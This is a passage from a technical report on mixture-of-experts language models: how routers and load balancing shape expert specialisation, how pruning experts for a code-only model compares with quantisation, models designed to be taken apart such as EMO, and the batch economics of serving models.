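A Python file also mixes English comments, numbers, brackets and invented names, and the router handles each token separately. The survey *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that experts tend to group by topic when a router makes one decision for a whole input, while a decision for every token produces finer divisions. The sixteen specialists that Seto and colleagues trained at Apple used one decision per text, which is why one of them could handle most court opinions.

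Much of the model has no alternatives to choose from. Chen and Yao counted the parameters in each part:

| Part of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Parameters | When the model uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Experts that the router chooses among | 32.2 billion (89.6%) | 8 of 256 per layer for each token |
| Attention, embeddings, shared experts and small scaling parameters | 2.4 billion | Every token |
| Component for predicting several tokens ahead | 0.8 billion | Optional, for speed |
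| Image processing | 0.4 billion | Images |

Embeddings are the tables that turn tokens into numbers at the start and numbers back into tokens at the end. Each token uses only about 3% of the parameters in the first row, or roughly a billion. But the model uses about 3 billion parameters per token in total, so about two thirds of the computation happens in parts that the model uses for Python, poetry and law alike, and even a perfect set of Python experts would be useless without those parts.

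### How load balancing spreads a document over many experts

Without correction, a router tends to use a few experts much more than the others. Those experts get more training, so they improve and the router picks them even more often, while the others take up memory and contribute little. Uneven use also slows training, because developers place experts on different processors and the busiest processor holds up the rest.

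Developers usually prevent this with a load-balancing loss, a penalty that training minimises along with the ordinary prediction loss:

load-balancing loss = n × Σ (f_i × P_i)

Here, n is the number of experts, f_i is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and P_i is the average probability the router gives that expert. Suppose a layer has four experts, and the router sends each token to one of them with a probability of 1. If each expert gets a quarter of the tokens, the loss is 4 × 4 × (1/4 × 1/4) = 1, the lowest possible value for this router. If one expert gets every token, the loss is 4.

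The load-balancing loss depends on which tokens are counted. Suppose a model has four experts, and each handles one of four equally long documents: a Python file, a court opinion, a recipe and a Polish news story. Counted over all four documents, the load is perfectly even and the loss is 1. Counted over the Python file alone, one expert processes every token and the loss is 4. The same is true of the other three documents, so averaging the losses of the individual documents also gives 4. Training on that average pushes the router to spread the Python file over all four experts, although the overall load was already even.

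According to *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), most open training software calculated the loss separately on each processor, which handles only a few documents at a time, often from the same field. Qiu and colleagues, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen team, had the processors share their counts so that the loss covered up to 512 documents at once.

Under the usual method, the models used their experts about equally on English literature, and no expert processed more than 15% of the tokens in code or mathematics. With the wider count, the models clearly favoured certain experts, and many experts processed over 20% of mathematics tokens. The experts used most for code hardly overlapped with those used most for Chinese text.

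The models also improved. For one with 15 billion parameters, perplexity fell from 5.78 to 5.60, and the score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 48% to 54%. In a control experiment, the researchers calculated the loss on a random sample of tokens from the whole batch, with no more tokens than one processor handles. This gave nearly the full benefit, which showed that the variety of the tokens was responsible.

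*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation. The router's scores are a linear function of the hidden state, so tokens with similar hidden states get similar experts. Anything that all the tokens in a batch share pushes them towards the same experts. The paper proves, for a simplified version of the loss, that training reduces the penalty by making the router ignore what the tokens share. In a batch of only Python, that presumably includes the fact that it is Python.

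A model's division of work among its experts forms early in training. When Qiu and colleagues switched a model to the wider count after a tenth of its training, it gained less than 60% of the benefit of using that count throughout. Someone who downloads a finished model therefore has little chance of changing how it divides its work.

Even if experts specialised perfectly by language, there wouldn't be a single Python expert. If Python made up 5% of the training text and had experts entirely to itself, spreading the work evenly across the experts in a model like Qwen3.6 would give Python 5% of them, or about 13 in every layer and 510 in the whole model.

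### Words, tasks or subjects?

Early evidence suggested that experts do not specialise by subject. "Mixtral of Experts" (2024), which describes a model with eight experts per layer, reported no obvious link between a text's topic and the experts used to process it. "OpenMoE" (2024) found that routing depended mainly on the token itself, regardless of context. The word "for" would therefore go to mostly the same experts in a Python loop as in an English sentence.

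Both results may reflect how these models were trained. Qiu and colleagues blame load balancing over too few documents. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that Mixtral's experts started as copies of one network, and that OpenMoE hadn't trained for long enough. They put the word "apple" into an everyday context and a coding context in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The first layer used mostly the same experts in both contexts, but the selection diverged in later layers.

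In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue that experts specialise in narrow tasks. They examined every expert in 14 layers from three models. For each expert, they collected the 20 passages where its output was largest and had another language model describe the expert's task in one sentence. One expert completes chemical names with endings such as "-amine". Another closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and a third supplies abbreviations used in fantasy role-playing games. An expert for patents and legal documents came closest to covering a subject.

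To test the descriptions, the researchers wrote new sentences in which a particular expert should help predict a particular word. The expert was usually among the eight biggest contributors to that word. On sentences written for other experts, the router didn't select it at all in 80% of cases.

They also sorted the model's vocabulary into groups and measured how strongly each expert favoured particular groups. In the late layers, experts looked much more specialised with 5,000 narrow groups than with ten broad ones. This supports the idea that experts specialise in narrow tasks, but less strongly than it seems, because using finer groups almost always increases the measured difference between two distributions.

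In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) dispute the idea that an expert has one job. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into thousands of features, most of which correspond to something a person can recognise. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They then sorted descriptions of the features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's 20 features would be expected to fall into one group if it specialised in a subject, and into about 16.6 groups if the features were unrelated. The averages were 10.8 for OLMoE, a small open model, and 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b.

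One expert responded both to C and C++ preprocessor directives (instructions to the compiler) and to herbs and spices. Lasy and colleagues think such combinations are useful because compiler instructions and recipes rarely appear in the same text, so one expert can handle both with little interference. Requiring an expert's features to fall in a single group is a strict test of subject specialisation, since an expert for all programming might reasonably cover several of the 50 groups. But an average of 11 groups is much broader than any ordinary subject. An expert's features are still more closely related than they would be by chance.

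The two teams also disagree about how well a short description captures an expert. Herbst and colleagues report that most of their descriptions scored above 0.8, where 1 is perfect. Half the passages in their test used the expert, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 0.67. Lasy and colleagues used a harder test, in which only 15% of the passages used the expert and always answering "yes" would score 0.26. On this test, descriptions made by Herbst's method scored 0.31 for OLMoE and 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b, while Lasy and colleagues' longer descriptions scored 0.60 and 0.49.

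The studies partly measure different things. Herbst and colleagues looked at the moments when an expert has the most influence, which are likely to show its main role. Lasy and colleagues looked at everything that leads the router to choose it, including its minor roles. Those minor roles also matter when deciding which experts to delete, because removing the herbs-and-spices expert could make a model worse at C++.

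### Subjects at the level of neurons

Each expert in Qwen3.6 has 512 neurons, its smallest working parts. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for specialisation among the neurons of six models, including Qwen3.6. They used chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code, and ranked neurons by how much each contributed to a layer's output, taking the router's weights into account.

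They then compared the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer. Two separate samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, depending on the model, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%. Chance would give about 6%. The models therefore have neurons that matter particularly for code, as well as a substantial number that matter for several domains.

The neurons on only one domain's list were also concentrated in certain experts. In Qwen3.6, about 13% of the experts held 83% of an average domain's exclusive neurons. These experts' share of routing was about 21 percentage points higher for their own domain than for other domains.

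Across the six models, exclusive neurons averaged only 28% to 40% of a domain's most important ones, so they probably couldn't be removed and used alone. The others were also important for at least one other kind of text, and the experts that held them served several domains. Zhou and colleagues conclude that both earlier accounts were partly right. Domains leave a clear pattern among the neurons, but the boundaries between experts don't follow it.

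The form of a text also affects which neurons are listed for a subject. Lists from multiple-choice questions and longer writing tasks on the same subject had only 35% of their neurons in common, while lists from two samples of the same form had more than 60% in common. Code appeared only as writing tasks, so some of the neurons attributed to it may be for producing long answers of any kind.

The influence of form may help explain why *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found almost no specialisation by subject. The researchers tested three models on multiple-choice questions in nine fields, from mathematics to law. In the layers they describe in detail, a group of two to five experts, which they call a standing committee, received between 30% and 70% of the router's weight, whatever the field. When they blocked this group in a single layer of one model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite,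 accuracy fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, depending on the layer.

However, they measured routing only at the last token of each question, where questions in every field look much alike, and they didn't use a dataset of program code. They also didn't check how much damage blocking other experts would do. Still, if a few experts handle grammar and the form of a question in every field, a model used for Python programming would need them too.

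### What text and code prefer in Qwen3.6

Chen and Yao provide the most direct evidence about code. They recorded which experts Qwen3.6 used for 500,000 tokens each of Wikipedia articles and code, then took the 64 experts that each kind of text used most in each layer. If the two sets were unrelated, they would share a quarter of their experts, or 16. They shared 16.4%, or between ten and eleven, so experts used heavily for one kind of text tended to be used less for the other.

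The researchers then asked how much of the routing for code would remain if each layer kept only half of its experts. The 128 experts used most for code accounted for 81% of it, while the 128 used most for Wikipedia accounted for only 38%, less than the 50% or so expected from a random half. The difference in routing between the two kinds of text also grew with depth, and was about two and a half times as large in the last layer as in the first.

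The experts do specialise, but ranking them by use gives no clear place to cut. The less-used half still received 19% of the routing for code, and almost every expert in every layer was active for both kinds of text. The half used most for code and the half used most for the other text together covered 198 of the 256 experts. Someone keeping both halves could remove less than a quarter of the experts, which makes it hard to produce a smaller model that is good at everything. A programmer who needs only code can discard more, though routing shares don't show how much worse the model's answers would get.

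*What Gets Activated* (2026) defines a "domain expert" as one to which the router preferentially sends tokens from a domain, though the expert may also process tokens from other domains. The paper separately counts "driver experts", which strongly affect performance in the domain, because frequent use doesn't prove that an expert is important.

Chen and Yao used only Python code, so their figures can't show whether an expert specialises in Python or in code generally. The training experiments on programming languages suggest that the two would be hard to separate, since training on one language usually helped with others. An expert that helps with loops or indentation in Python may well do the same in other languages.

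### Languages at the two ends of the network

Natural languages come closer to having their own experts, but only in some layers. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared how four models routed English passages with how they routed translations of those passages into twelve other languages. The differences were large in the first and last layers and much smaller in between. This suggests that the early layers turn each language into a largely common form, the middle layers work on the content, and the last layers produce words in the right language.

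The pattern was clearest for languages that a model handles well. The closer a language's middle-layer routing was to that of English, the better the model answered comprehension questions in that language. For Bambara, a West African language in which the models scored little better than chance, the routing stayed different from that of English throughout.

Bandarkar and colleagues also looked for experts whose share of tokens was at least 30 percentage points higher in another language than in English, or in mathematics or medicine than in general text. No expert met this condition for both a language and a subject. When they steered the middle layers towards the experts that a model uses for mathematics in English, average scores on mathematics problems in ten other languages rose by 1.4 to 2.6 points in the three models they tested. It seems that a model can use its mathematical ability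 in every language as long as the router selects the right experts.

*Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested the roles of different layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B by blocking the experts that one language used far more than the others. Blocking the Swahili experts reduced the model's score on Swahili mathematics problems from 55% to 7% in the early layers, 48% in the middle layers and 20% in the late layers. Blocking the French experts had almost no effect at any depth. Common languages other than English and Chinese had few experts of their own and relied mostly on shared ones, so a French speaker could take out little to use separately. A programmer who works in English could probably do without the Swahili experts, but those are mainly in the early and late layers.

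### Giving experts a language on purpose

Developers who want an expert for each programming language have to plan for it before or during training. *FPMoE* (2026) describes a model for functional programming languages, which build programs mainly from functions that leave existing data unchanged. Its developers first trained separate versions of a model on individual languages, then started the experts from these versions so that the router would be more likely to divide tokens by language. Even this model has a shared expert that processes every token, because its developers did not expect an expert for one language to learn the languages' shared ideas on its own.

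## How much of a general model can be removed for someone who only writes code?

A programmer can delete about half of the experts in some general mixture-of-experts models and still get nearly the same results on short Python problems. The result isn't a pure code model, because much of what remains is used for every kind of text. Storing the whole model at about three bits per parameter saves as much memory and does as little harm, so deletion makes sense mainly on machines with too little memory for the three-bit version. Deletion might work much better on models trained from the start to have parts removed.

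### How expert pruning works

Developers can prune experts without training the model. They first run calibration text, a sample of the kind of text the smaller model will have to handle, through the full model. For each token in each layer, they record which experts the router chooses, how much weight it gives them and how large their outputs are. They use these records to score every expert, then delete the lowest-scoring ones along with their entries in the router. The router then chooses the best of the remaining experts for each token and rescales their weights to add up to 1.

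Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, proposed a score that later studies use as a standard of comparison:

S_j = (1/n_j) × Σ g_j(x) × ‖f_j(x)‖

Here n_j is the number of tokens routed to expert j, g_j(x) is the router's weight for that expert, and ‖f_j(x)‖ is the size of the expert's output. The sum covers only those n_j tokens, so rare use doesn't lower an expert's score. Suppose one expert processes 1% of tokens, with a weight of 0.2 and an output of size 10, and another processes 20%, with a weight of 0.1 and an output of size 5. Their scores are 2 and 0.5, so REAP would delete the second expert before the first. Another rule, called routing mass, averages an expert's weight over all tokens, including those it never processed. The scores are then 0.002 and 0.02, so routing mass would delete the first expert before the second.

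Developers can also merge similar experts by averaging their parameters, but the router can then no longer mix those experts differently for each token. When Lasby and colleagues halved the number of experts in Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, its average score on code fell from 55.8% to 54.1% with the pruning method REAP and to below 40% with two merging methods.

The calibration text has to match the job. With general web text instead of code, coding scores collapsed, in some cases to zero.

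Pruning also worked on very large models. Qwen3-Coder-480B, a coding model, solved 54.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from software projects, and 52.2% after REAP removed half its experts. The score of Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, rose from 55.4% to 57.6%. Both models scored zero when the experts kept were instead the ones used most often. But after pruning with REAP, Kimi K2's score on conversations that require several rounds of tool use fell from 35.5% to 16.4%, which would matter to anyone using it as a coding agent.

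### Half of Qwen3.6

These models are far too big for a laptop. In *Half the Experts, All the Code*, Jha (2026) pruned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 256 experts in each of its 40 layers. About 70% of the calibration text was programming and tool use, including records of an AI agent fixing bugs, and the rest was general conversation. Jha tested the pruned models on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, versions of the two Python benchmarks with stricter checks. The table shows the results of pruning with REAP. Perplexity on general chat indicates how much ability the model lost outside programming.

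| Experts kept | Parameters | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | Perplexity on general chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36.0 billion | 89.0% | 77.2% | 5.2 |
| 75% | 27.0 billion | 89.0% | 75.9% | 5.8 |
| 50% | 19.0 billion | 89.6% | 72.8% | 12.0 |
| 37.5% | 15.0 billion | 86.0% | 73.3% | 31.0 |
| 25% | 10.9 billion | 78.7% | 65.9% | 30.9 |

When half the experts are removed, the change on HumanEval+ is well within chance variation. The drop on MBPP+ is statistically significant, so the removal does hurt coding performance, even on short problems. Most of the damage is outside programming, where perplexity rises 2.3 times. This is acceptable for someone who only wants code, as long as the model can still interpret the request.

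With only a quarter of its experts left, the model loses 10 points on HumanEval+ and 11 on MBPP+. The damage looks like a general loss of capacity rather than the loss of particular experts that certain problems need, so a better choice of experts can only partly prevent it. Jha ran the full model on its own solutions and measured how much weight its router gave to the experts that had been removed from the pruned model. The share averaged between 49% and 60%, and was only about one percentage point higher for problems that the pruned model failed than for those it solved.

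A short finetuning raised the quarter-size model's score from 78.7% to 84.1% on HumanEval+ and from 65.9% to 68.5% on MBPP+. The model trained for under three hours on the full model's answers to the calibration prompts. Jha left the surviving experts unchanged and adjusted only the routers and small additions to the parts that process every token.

### Why keeping only the code experts fails

Jha tried keeping the experts that matter much more for code than for other text, ranking them by the ratio of their contribution on code to their contribution on general text. The table compares this rule with others on Qwen3.6 and on Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which has 128 experts per layer. The scores are for HumanEval+, and "collapse" means that the model produced too much empty or repetitive output to complete the test.

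| Rule for keeping experts | Qwen3.6, half kept | Qwen3.6, a quarter kept | Gemma 4, half kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAP | 89.6% | 78.7% | 76.2% |
| Routing mass | 87.2% | collapse | 89.0% |
| Output size alone | 88.4% | 72.0% | 61.0% |
| Ratio of code to general text | 20.1% | collapse | 64.0% |
| Random choice | 31.1% | collapse | 9.1% |
| No pruning | 89.0% | 89.0% | 92.7% |

On Qwen3.6, keeping the most code-specific experts worked worse than keeping experts at random. An expert that does the same essential work for every kind of text gets a ratio near 1, so this rule removes it and keeps experts that contribute little, but mostly on code. A programmer needs the general experts as much as the specialised ones. This result is probably the clearest evidence against the idea that a general model contains a code model that could work on its own.

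The best rule also differed between the two models. REAP did best on Qwen3.6 but scored almost 13 points below routing mass on Gemma 4, and with only a quarter of Gemma's experts left it scored zero. With routing mass, Gemma did about as well with half its experts as the full model did on both benchmarks. Jha offers no explanation for the reversal, since the two models differ in several ways. Anyone who prunes a new model has to try several rules and test each result by having it write programs.

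Perplexity on code does not reliably show whether a reduced model can still write working programs. The Qwen3.6 model with randomly chosen experts had a lower perplexity on unseen code than the full model (4.8 compared with 5.4), but its HumanEval+ score was 58 percentage points lower. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each token when the preceding text is correct, whereas a model writing a program has to continue from its own mistakes.

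### Pruning against quantisation

Quantisation also saves memory, and it keeps every expert. Jha compared quantising Qwen3.6 with removing some of its experts, using careful quantisation for both. Bit counts are per parameter and approximate, and the names in brackets are two different 2-bit formats.

| Version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Size | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the experts, 4 bits | 11.4 GB | 90.2% | 72.0% |
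| All experts, 2 bits (IQ2_M) | 13.0 GB | 89.6% | 73.0% |
| Half the experts, 5 bits | 13.3 GB | 91.5% | 74.9% |
| All experts, 2 bits (Q2_K) | 13.5 GB | 84.8% | 75.4% |
| All experts, 3 bits | 17.1 GB | 89.0% | 77.5% |
| Half the experts, 8 bits | 19.75 GB | 89.6% | 72.8% |
| All experts, 4 bits | 22.3 GB | 88.4% | 75.9% |

At 17 gigabytes and above, quantisation is the better choice. The full model at 3 bits is smaller than the pruned one at 8 bits, equals it on HumanEval+ and beats it by almost 5 points on MBPP+. Jha concludes that pruning is better only when quantisation would have to go below 3 bits.

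Below 3 bits, the only statistically significant difference is between the pruned 5-bit model and the Q2_K version on HumanEval+. The differences between the pruned model and IQ2_M, which is slightly smaller, could be due to chance. Jha also let each model try again after showing it a test that its program had failed. With this extra attempt, the 13-gigabyte full model solved 86.0% of all the problems, compared with 85.8% for the 38-gigabyte 8-bit version. Coding tools often run programs and return the errors to the model, so quantisation may do less damage in daily use than on the benchmarks.

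The 3-bit model is too big for the programmer with the 16-gigabyte laptop. Either of the versions at around 13 gigabytes would fit, but with little room for anything else. Removing more of the model to make room would probably be a mistake. Jha tried to improve the quarter-size selection by using better calibration text and protecting experts important for general text, but the best version scored 82.9% on HumanEval+, compared with 89.6% for the IQ2_M model.

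Pruning doesn't speed up the model either, because each token still uses eight experts per layer.

### Harder problems show more damage

HumanEval+ and MBPP+ consist of short Python exercises, and Jha switched off the models' reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering. Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, tested pruned models on LiveCodeBench, which has harder programming problems. Removing half the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B with REAP reduced its score from 60.6% to 52.5%.

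Lasby and colleagues had found no loss on LiveCodeBench after the same cut to the same model, but in their test the full model solved only 30.2% of the problems. The higher starting score in the newer study suggests that the model reasoned at length, which would give small errors more chances to build up. Differences in calibration text may also have contributed to the different results.

The newer study's main contribution is a better way to choose experts. REAP scores each expert separately, so it may keep two that do the same job and delete a weaker one whose job no other expert can do. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues instead look for the group that best reproduces the layer's original output. Trying every possible group of 64 out of 128 experts is out of the question, so they give each expert a number z between 0 and 1, like a volume control, and compute an approximate output:

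ỹ = Σ z_e a_e f_e(x) / Σ z_e a_e

Here a_e is the router's score for expert e, f_e(x) is the expert's output, and both sums run over all the experts in the layer. The researchers adjust the z values in small steps to bring ỹ as close as possible to the layer's original output, then keep the experts with the highest z values. If two experts do the same job, lowering one's z value does little harm when the other's is raised, so the method can identify one of them as redundant.

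After removing experts, the method adjusts the parameters of the remaining ones, layer by layer, to compensate. This raised the LiveCodeBench score from REAP's 52.5% to 56.6% with half the experts, and from 38.4% to 53.5% with 48 of 128. The adjustment recovered most of the loss from the deeper cut, but the pruned model still scored 7 points below the full one.

### Cutting down to one language

Jha's calibration text covered programming in general, so even the successful cut produced a code model rather than a Python model. Puccioni, Farshin and colleagues (2025) pruned for single languages in *Deriving Coding-Specific Sub-Models from LLMs using Resource-Efficient Pruning*, but they used Code Llama 13B, an older model without separate experts. They set half of its individual parameters to zero, choosing those that contributed least while the model processed sample code in one language. They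 tested each version on HumanEval problems in four languages. The scores are the percentage of problems solved within ten attempts.

| Language of the sample code | Python | Java | C++ | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 71.0 | 68.3 | 64.1 | 67.7 |
| Python | 61.0 | 55.2 | 54.2 | 59.3 |
| Java | 56.1 | 60.1 | 54.2 | 55.6 |
| C++ | 56.0 | 54.2 | 57.1 | 56.3 |
| JavaScript | 56.7 | 55.7 | 50.9 | 60.2 |

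In every column, the best pruned version is the one made with that column's language. Puccioni and colleagues take this as proof that single-language models can be extracted. But the effect is modest. The version pruned with the matching language scored about 1 to 4 points higher than the next best, while the pruning itself lowered scores by 7 to 10. The Python version also kept most of its ability in Java, so the parameters it lost were hardly specific to Java. Scattered zeros save memory only if the software stores them in a special compact form, whereas deleting an expert saves memory directly.

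Research on individual neurons suggests why there is so little to gain. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (Yin, Gu and Shen, 2025) identifies neurons that matter much more for one of five programming languages than for the others. In Llama 3.1 8B, these made up less than 0.7% of all neurons. Switching off the Python ones reduced the model's score from 46.3% to 7.9% in Python, but also from 40.9% to 9.2% in JavaScript. Switching off a set of neurons important for every language, under 1% of the total, left the model unable to solve any problems in any of the five languages.

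A Python programmer who deleted every neuron specific to C++, Java, Go and JavaScript would remove only about 0.35% of the model's neurons. The figure is this low partly because the method considers only the top 1% of neurons, which excludes many with a weaker preference for one language. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) used a different method on Llama 3.1 and couldn't identify any neurons specific to Java or C#. Yin and colleagues found that this second method identifies neurons less accurately, but both studies suggest that similar programming languages rely on mostly the same neurons.

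Pruning for translation between natural languages gives similar results. Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026), in *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, pruned OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which has 32 experts per layer. They ranked experts by routing mass and kept more of them in the first and last layers, where most language-specific processing happens. When they selected an average of eight experts per layer for each language separately, any two languages shared about six of the eight. A selection based on German, Japanese, Bengali and Egyptian Arabic worked about as well for Russian, Spanish and Mandarin. The remaining experts seem to be those needed for translation in general, with only a few specific to any one language.

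Removing half the experts lowered the average translation score from 0.942 to 0.930 on a scale from 0 to 1. With three quarters removed, the model scored 0.902 after finetuning on 10,000 translations by the original model. That is 0.04 below the original score, more than three times the loss from removing half, although the paper's abstract describes it as recovering the original performance. The smaller model's parameters took up 12 gigabytes instead of 39, but it needed as much computation per token.

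Google's TranslateGemma-4B, a model trained further for translation, scored 0.945 with 4.3 billion parameters, while the pruned model had 6.6 billion. In translation, at least, training a small specialist works better than pruning a general model. Martin and colleagues could do far less training than Google, and they suggest combining the two approaches.

### Models built to be taken apart

All these methods try to divide a model that its developers never meant to be divided. Developers can instead plan for the division during training, as in two earlier designs, Branch-Train-MiX and FlexOlmo. Both sort the training text into named domains such as mathematics or code, train separate experts on each, and join them into one mixture-of-experts model. A user can then take out the experts for one domain. *FPMoE* follows a similar pattern, with one expert each for Haskell, OCaml and Scala.

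*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) objects that this approach requires a label for every training document, that labels can be ambiguous, and that fixed domains limit the quality of the complete model. It also objects that users can't take the model apart in ways its developers didn't foresee. For example, a model divided into "code" and "medicine" has no ready-made part for hospital software.

Their own model, EMO, uses no labels. It relies on the fact that the tokens in one document usually belong to the same domain. In each layer, the router first calculates its average probabilities for the whole document:

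D = the d experts with the highest value of (1/T) × Σ p_t

T is the number of tokens in the document, and p_t is the list of probabilities that the router gives to the experts for token t. The router must select each token's eight experts from the pool D. If d is 32, a Python file can use only 32 of the 127 experts that the router chooses among, plus one shared expert. Another document may use a different pool.

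Because the pool for a Python file has to handle everything in the file, from brackets to English comments, its experts learn to work as a group. When the researchers grouped tokens by the experts that processed them, EMO's groups matched subjects such as health, news and US politics, while those of an otherwise identical standard model matched prepositions, proper names and definite articles.

During training, load balancing had to cover many documents at once, as in the experiments by Qiu and colleagues. The researchers also varied the pool size at random from document to document. A model trained only with pools of 32 did well with 32 experts but worse with other numbers.

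EMO has 14 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, and was trained on a trillion tokens. To test it, Wang and colleagues used sample questions from each subject in two collections of exam questions, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, to select experts for that subject.

| Experts kept for each subject | Average loss, EMO | Average loss, standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1 point | about 10 points |
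| 12.5% | about 3 points | about 15 points |

A single sample question with worked examples was enough to select a good set of experts. In a smaller experiment with 130 billion training tokens, 32 experts taken from EMO matched or beat a standard 32-expert model trained from scratch, except on a mixed category of exam questions called "other". The extracted experts did worse there, as would be expected if each group had specialised.

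This made the complete EMO model slightly worse than the standard model on four of the five sets of tests, although the paper says that the two match.

| Complete model | Standard | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| School mathematics problems | 13.9 | 12.0 |

Developers may be able to get some of the benefit by adding a training stage to a model they already have. The researchers took the standard model after a trillion tokens and applied the pool rule only during a last stage of 50 billion. With a quarter of its experts, this model scored 38.8% on MMLU, compared with 42.3% when complete. That 3.5-point loss is bigger than EMO's but much smaller than the standard model's.

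### Why did the standard model break when Qwen3.6 didn't?

*EMO* says that standard mixture-of-experts models break when restricted to a subset of their experts, but Jha deleted half of Qwen3.6's experts without a detectable change on HumanEval+. The results differ partly because *EMO* kept fewer experts. It reports a loss of 10 points with a quarter of the experts kept and 15 points with an eighth. Qwen3.6 also lost 10 points on HumanEval+ when only a quarter of its experts were kept.

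The same loss in points does more damage to a model that started with a lower score. The standard model in the EMO study started at 42% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so losing 10 points removed more than half of its advantage over guessing. Qwen3.6 started at 89% and could still solve most of the problems after an equal loss.

The method for choosing experts probably explains some of this. Wang and colleagues used average routing probability and an established rule called EASY-EP, but not REAP or reconstruction. The choice of method matters a great deal when most of the experts are removed. Qwen3.6 collapsed when a quarter of its experts were kept on the basis of routing mass, which is close to Wang and colleagues' first method. When Markovic-Voronov and colleagues kept a quarter of the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model solved 32% of a set of mathematics problems with EASY-EP, 76%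 with REAP and 83% with their reconstruction method, compared with 96% for the full model. The standard model in the EMO study might therefore have performed better after pruning if another method had been used.

The number of experts is a weaker explanation. Qwen3.6 has 256 per layer and still has 64 after the deepest cut, while the standard model goes from 128 to 32. Having very few experts does seem to be a handicap, since Mixtral, with only eight per layer, lost more than half its score on basic Python problems when REAP removed four. But Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts, like the standard model, and its performance in mathematics held up fairly well after a cut to 32.

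The type of test may matter more. When Lasby and colleagues removed half the experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, its coding score fell by less than 2 points, but its average on multiple-choice questions fell from 72.1% to 50.3%. They had used code to choose which experts to keep, so some loss of other knowledge was expected, but using general web text instead improved the multiple-choice results only slightly. Facts may be spread over more experts than the skills needed to write a short program.

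Differences in size and training are the hardest to assess. Qwen3.6 has about two and a half times as many parameters as the standard model and three times as many active ones, and it was probably trained on many times more text. Longer training could produce several experts that can replace one another, or it could give each expert knowledge that the others lack. Neither study can show which happens. Jha didn't test Qwen3.6 on exam questions, and Wang and colleagues didn't test either of their models on writing programs, so EMO's advantage for a programmer is still unknown.

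## Why do providers prefer to serve one general model?

A company that serves language models over the internet saves money by processing many users' requests together. It can only do this for requests to the same model, so every extra specialist splits the users into smaller groups. Each specialist also needs its own data, tests and updates. A specialist can still be cheaper if it does far less arithmetic per token, especially on simple, high-volume tasks. A smaller model is much more useful on a private machine, where nobody else shares the memory.

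### Sharing the reading of memory

To generate text, a processor has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for every token. For a single user, this takes hundreds of times as long as the arithmetic. Providers therefore work on a batch of requests, fetching each parameter once and using it for the next token of every request. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time for one such step in the simplest case, where one processor runs a model with all its parameters active:

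time per step = max(p × N / M, 2 × N × b / C)

N is the number of parameters, p the number of bytes per parameter, M the number of bytes memory can deliver per second, b the number of requests in the batch and C the number of operations the processor can do per second. The first term is the reading time and the second is the arithmetic time. The two overlap, so the longer one determines the total time.

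The table applies the formula to a 27-billion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter. It uses Erdil's figures for NVIDIA's H100 processor and his assumed rent of $2 an hour.

| Requests in the batch | Time per step | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2 ms | $4.55 |
| 30 | 8.2 ms | $0.15 |
| 300 | 8.2 ms | $0.015 |
| 600 | 16.2 ms | $0.015 |

A provider can process up to about 300 requests in one batch, with each extra request adding no delay and almost no cost. Beyond that, larger batches take longer and don't reduce the cost per request any further. Real costs are higher, partly because each request has its own stored context (intermediate results for the text so far) that other requests can't share, and because large models need several processors that exchange data. Erdil's fuller calculation gives a cost of 27 cents per million tokens for Llama 3 70B, with 136 requests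 per batch.

A small specialist model that uses all its parameters saves computation. With 2.7 billion parameters, it would cost a tenth as much to run as the model in the table at the same batch size. But if it had only a tenth of the users, its batches would contain 3 requests instead of 30, and its cost per token would be the same 15 cents.

### Splitting a mixture-of-experts model

Mixture-of-experts models need even bigger batches. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, each token uses 8 of the 128 experts in a layer, so an expert processes an average of only one token for every 16 requests. Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, estimate that a batch needs about 1,600 requests before arithmetic takes longer than reading. In smaller batches, the time depends mainly on how many different experts the processor has to read. If the router uses all experts equally, that number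 is

experts read = n × (1 − (1 − k/n)^b)

where n is the number of experts in the layer and k the number each token uses. One request needs 8 experts and 16 requests need about 82. Oncescu and colleagues tested the importance of reading by redirecting some tokens to experts that other requests in the batch already needed. At 16 requests, this cut the time spent in these layers by 39%, with no significant loss of accuracy.

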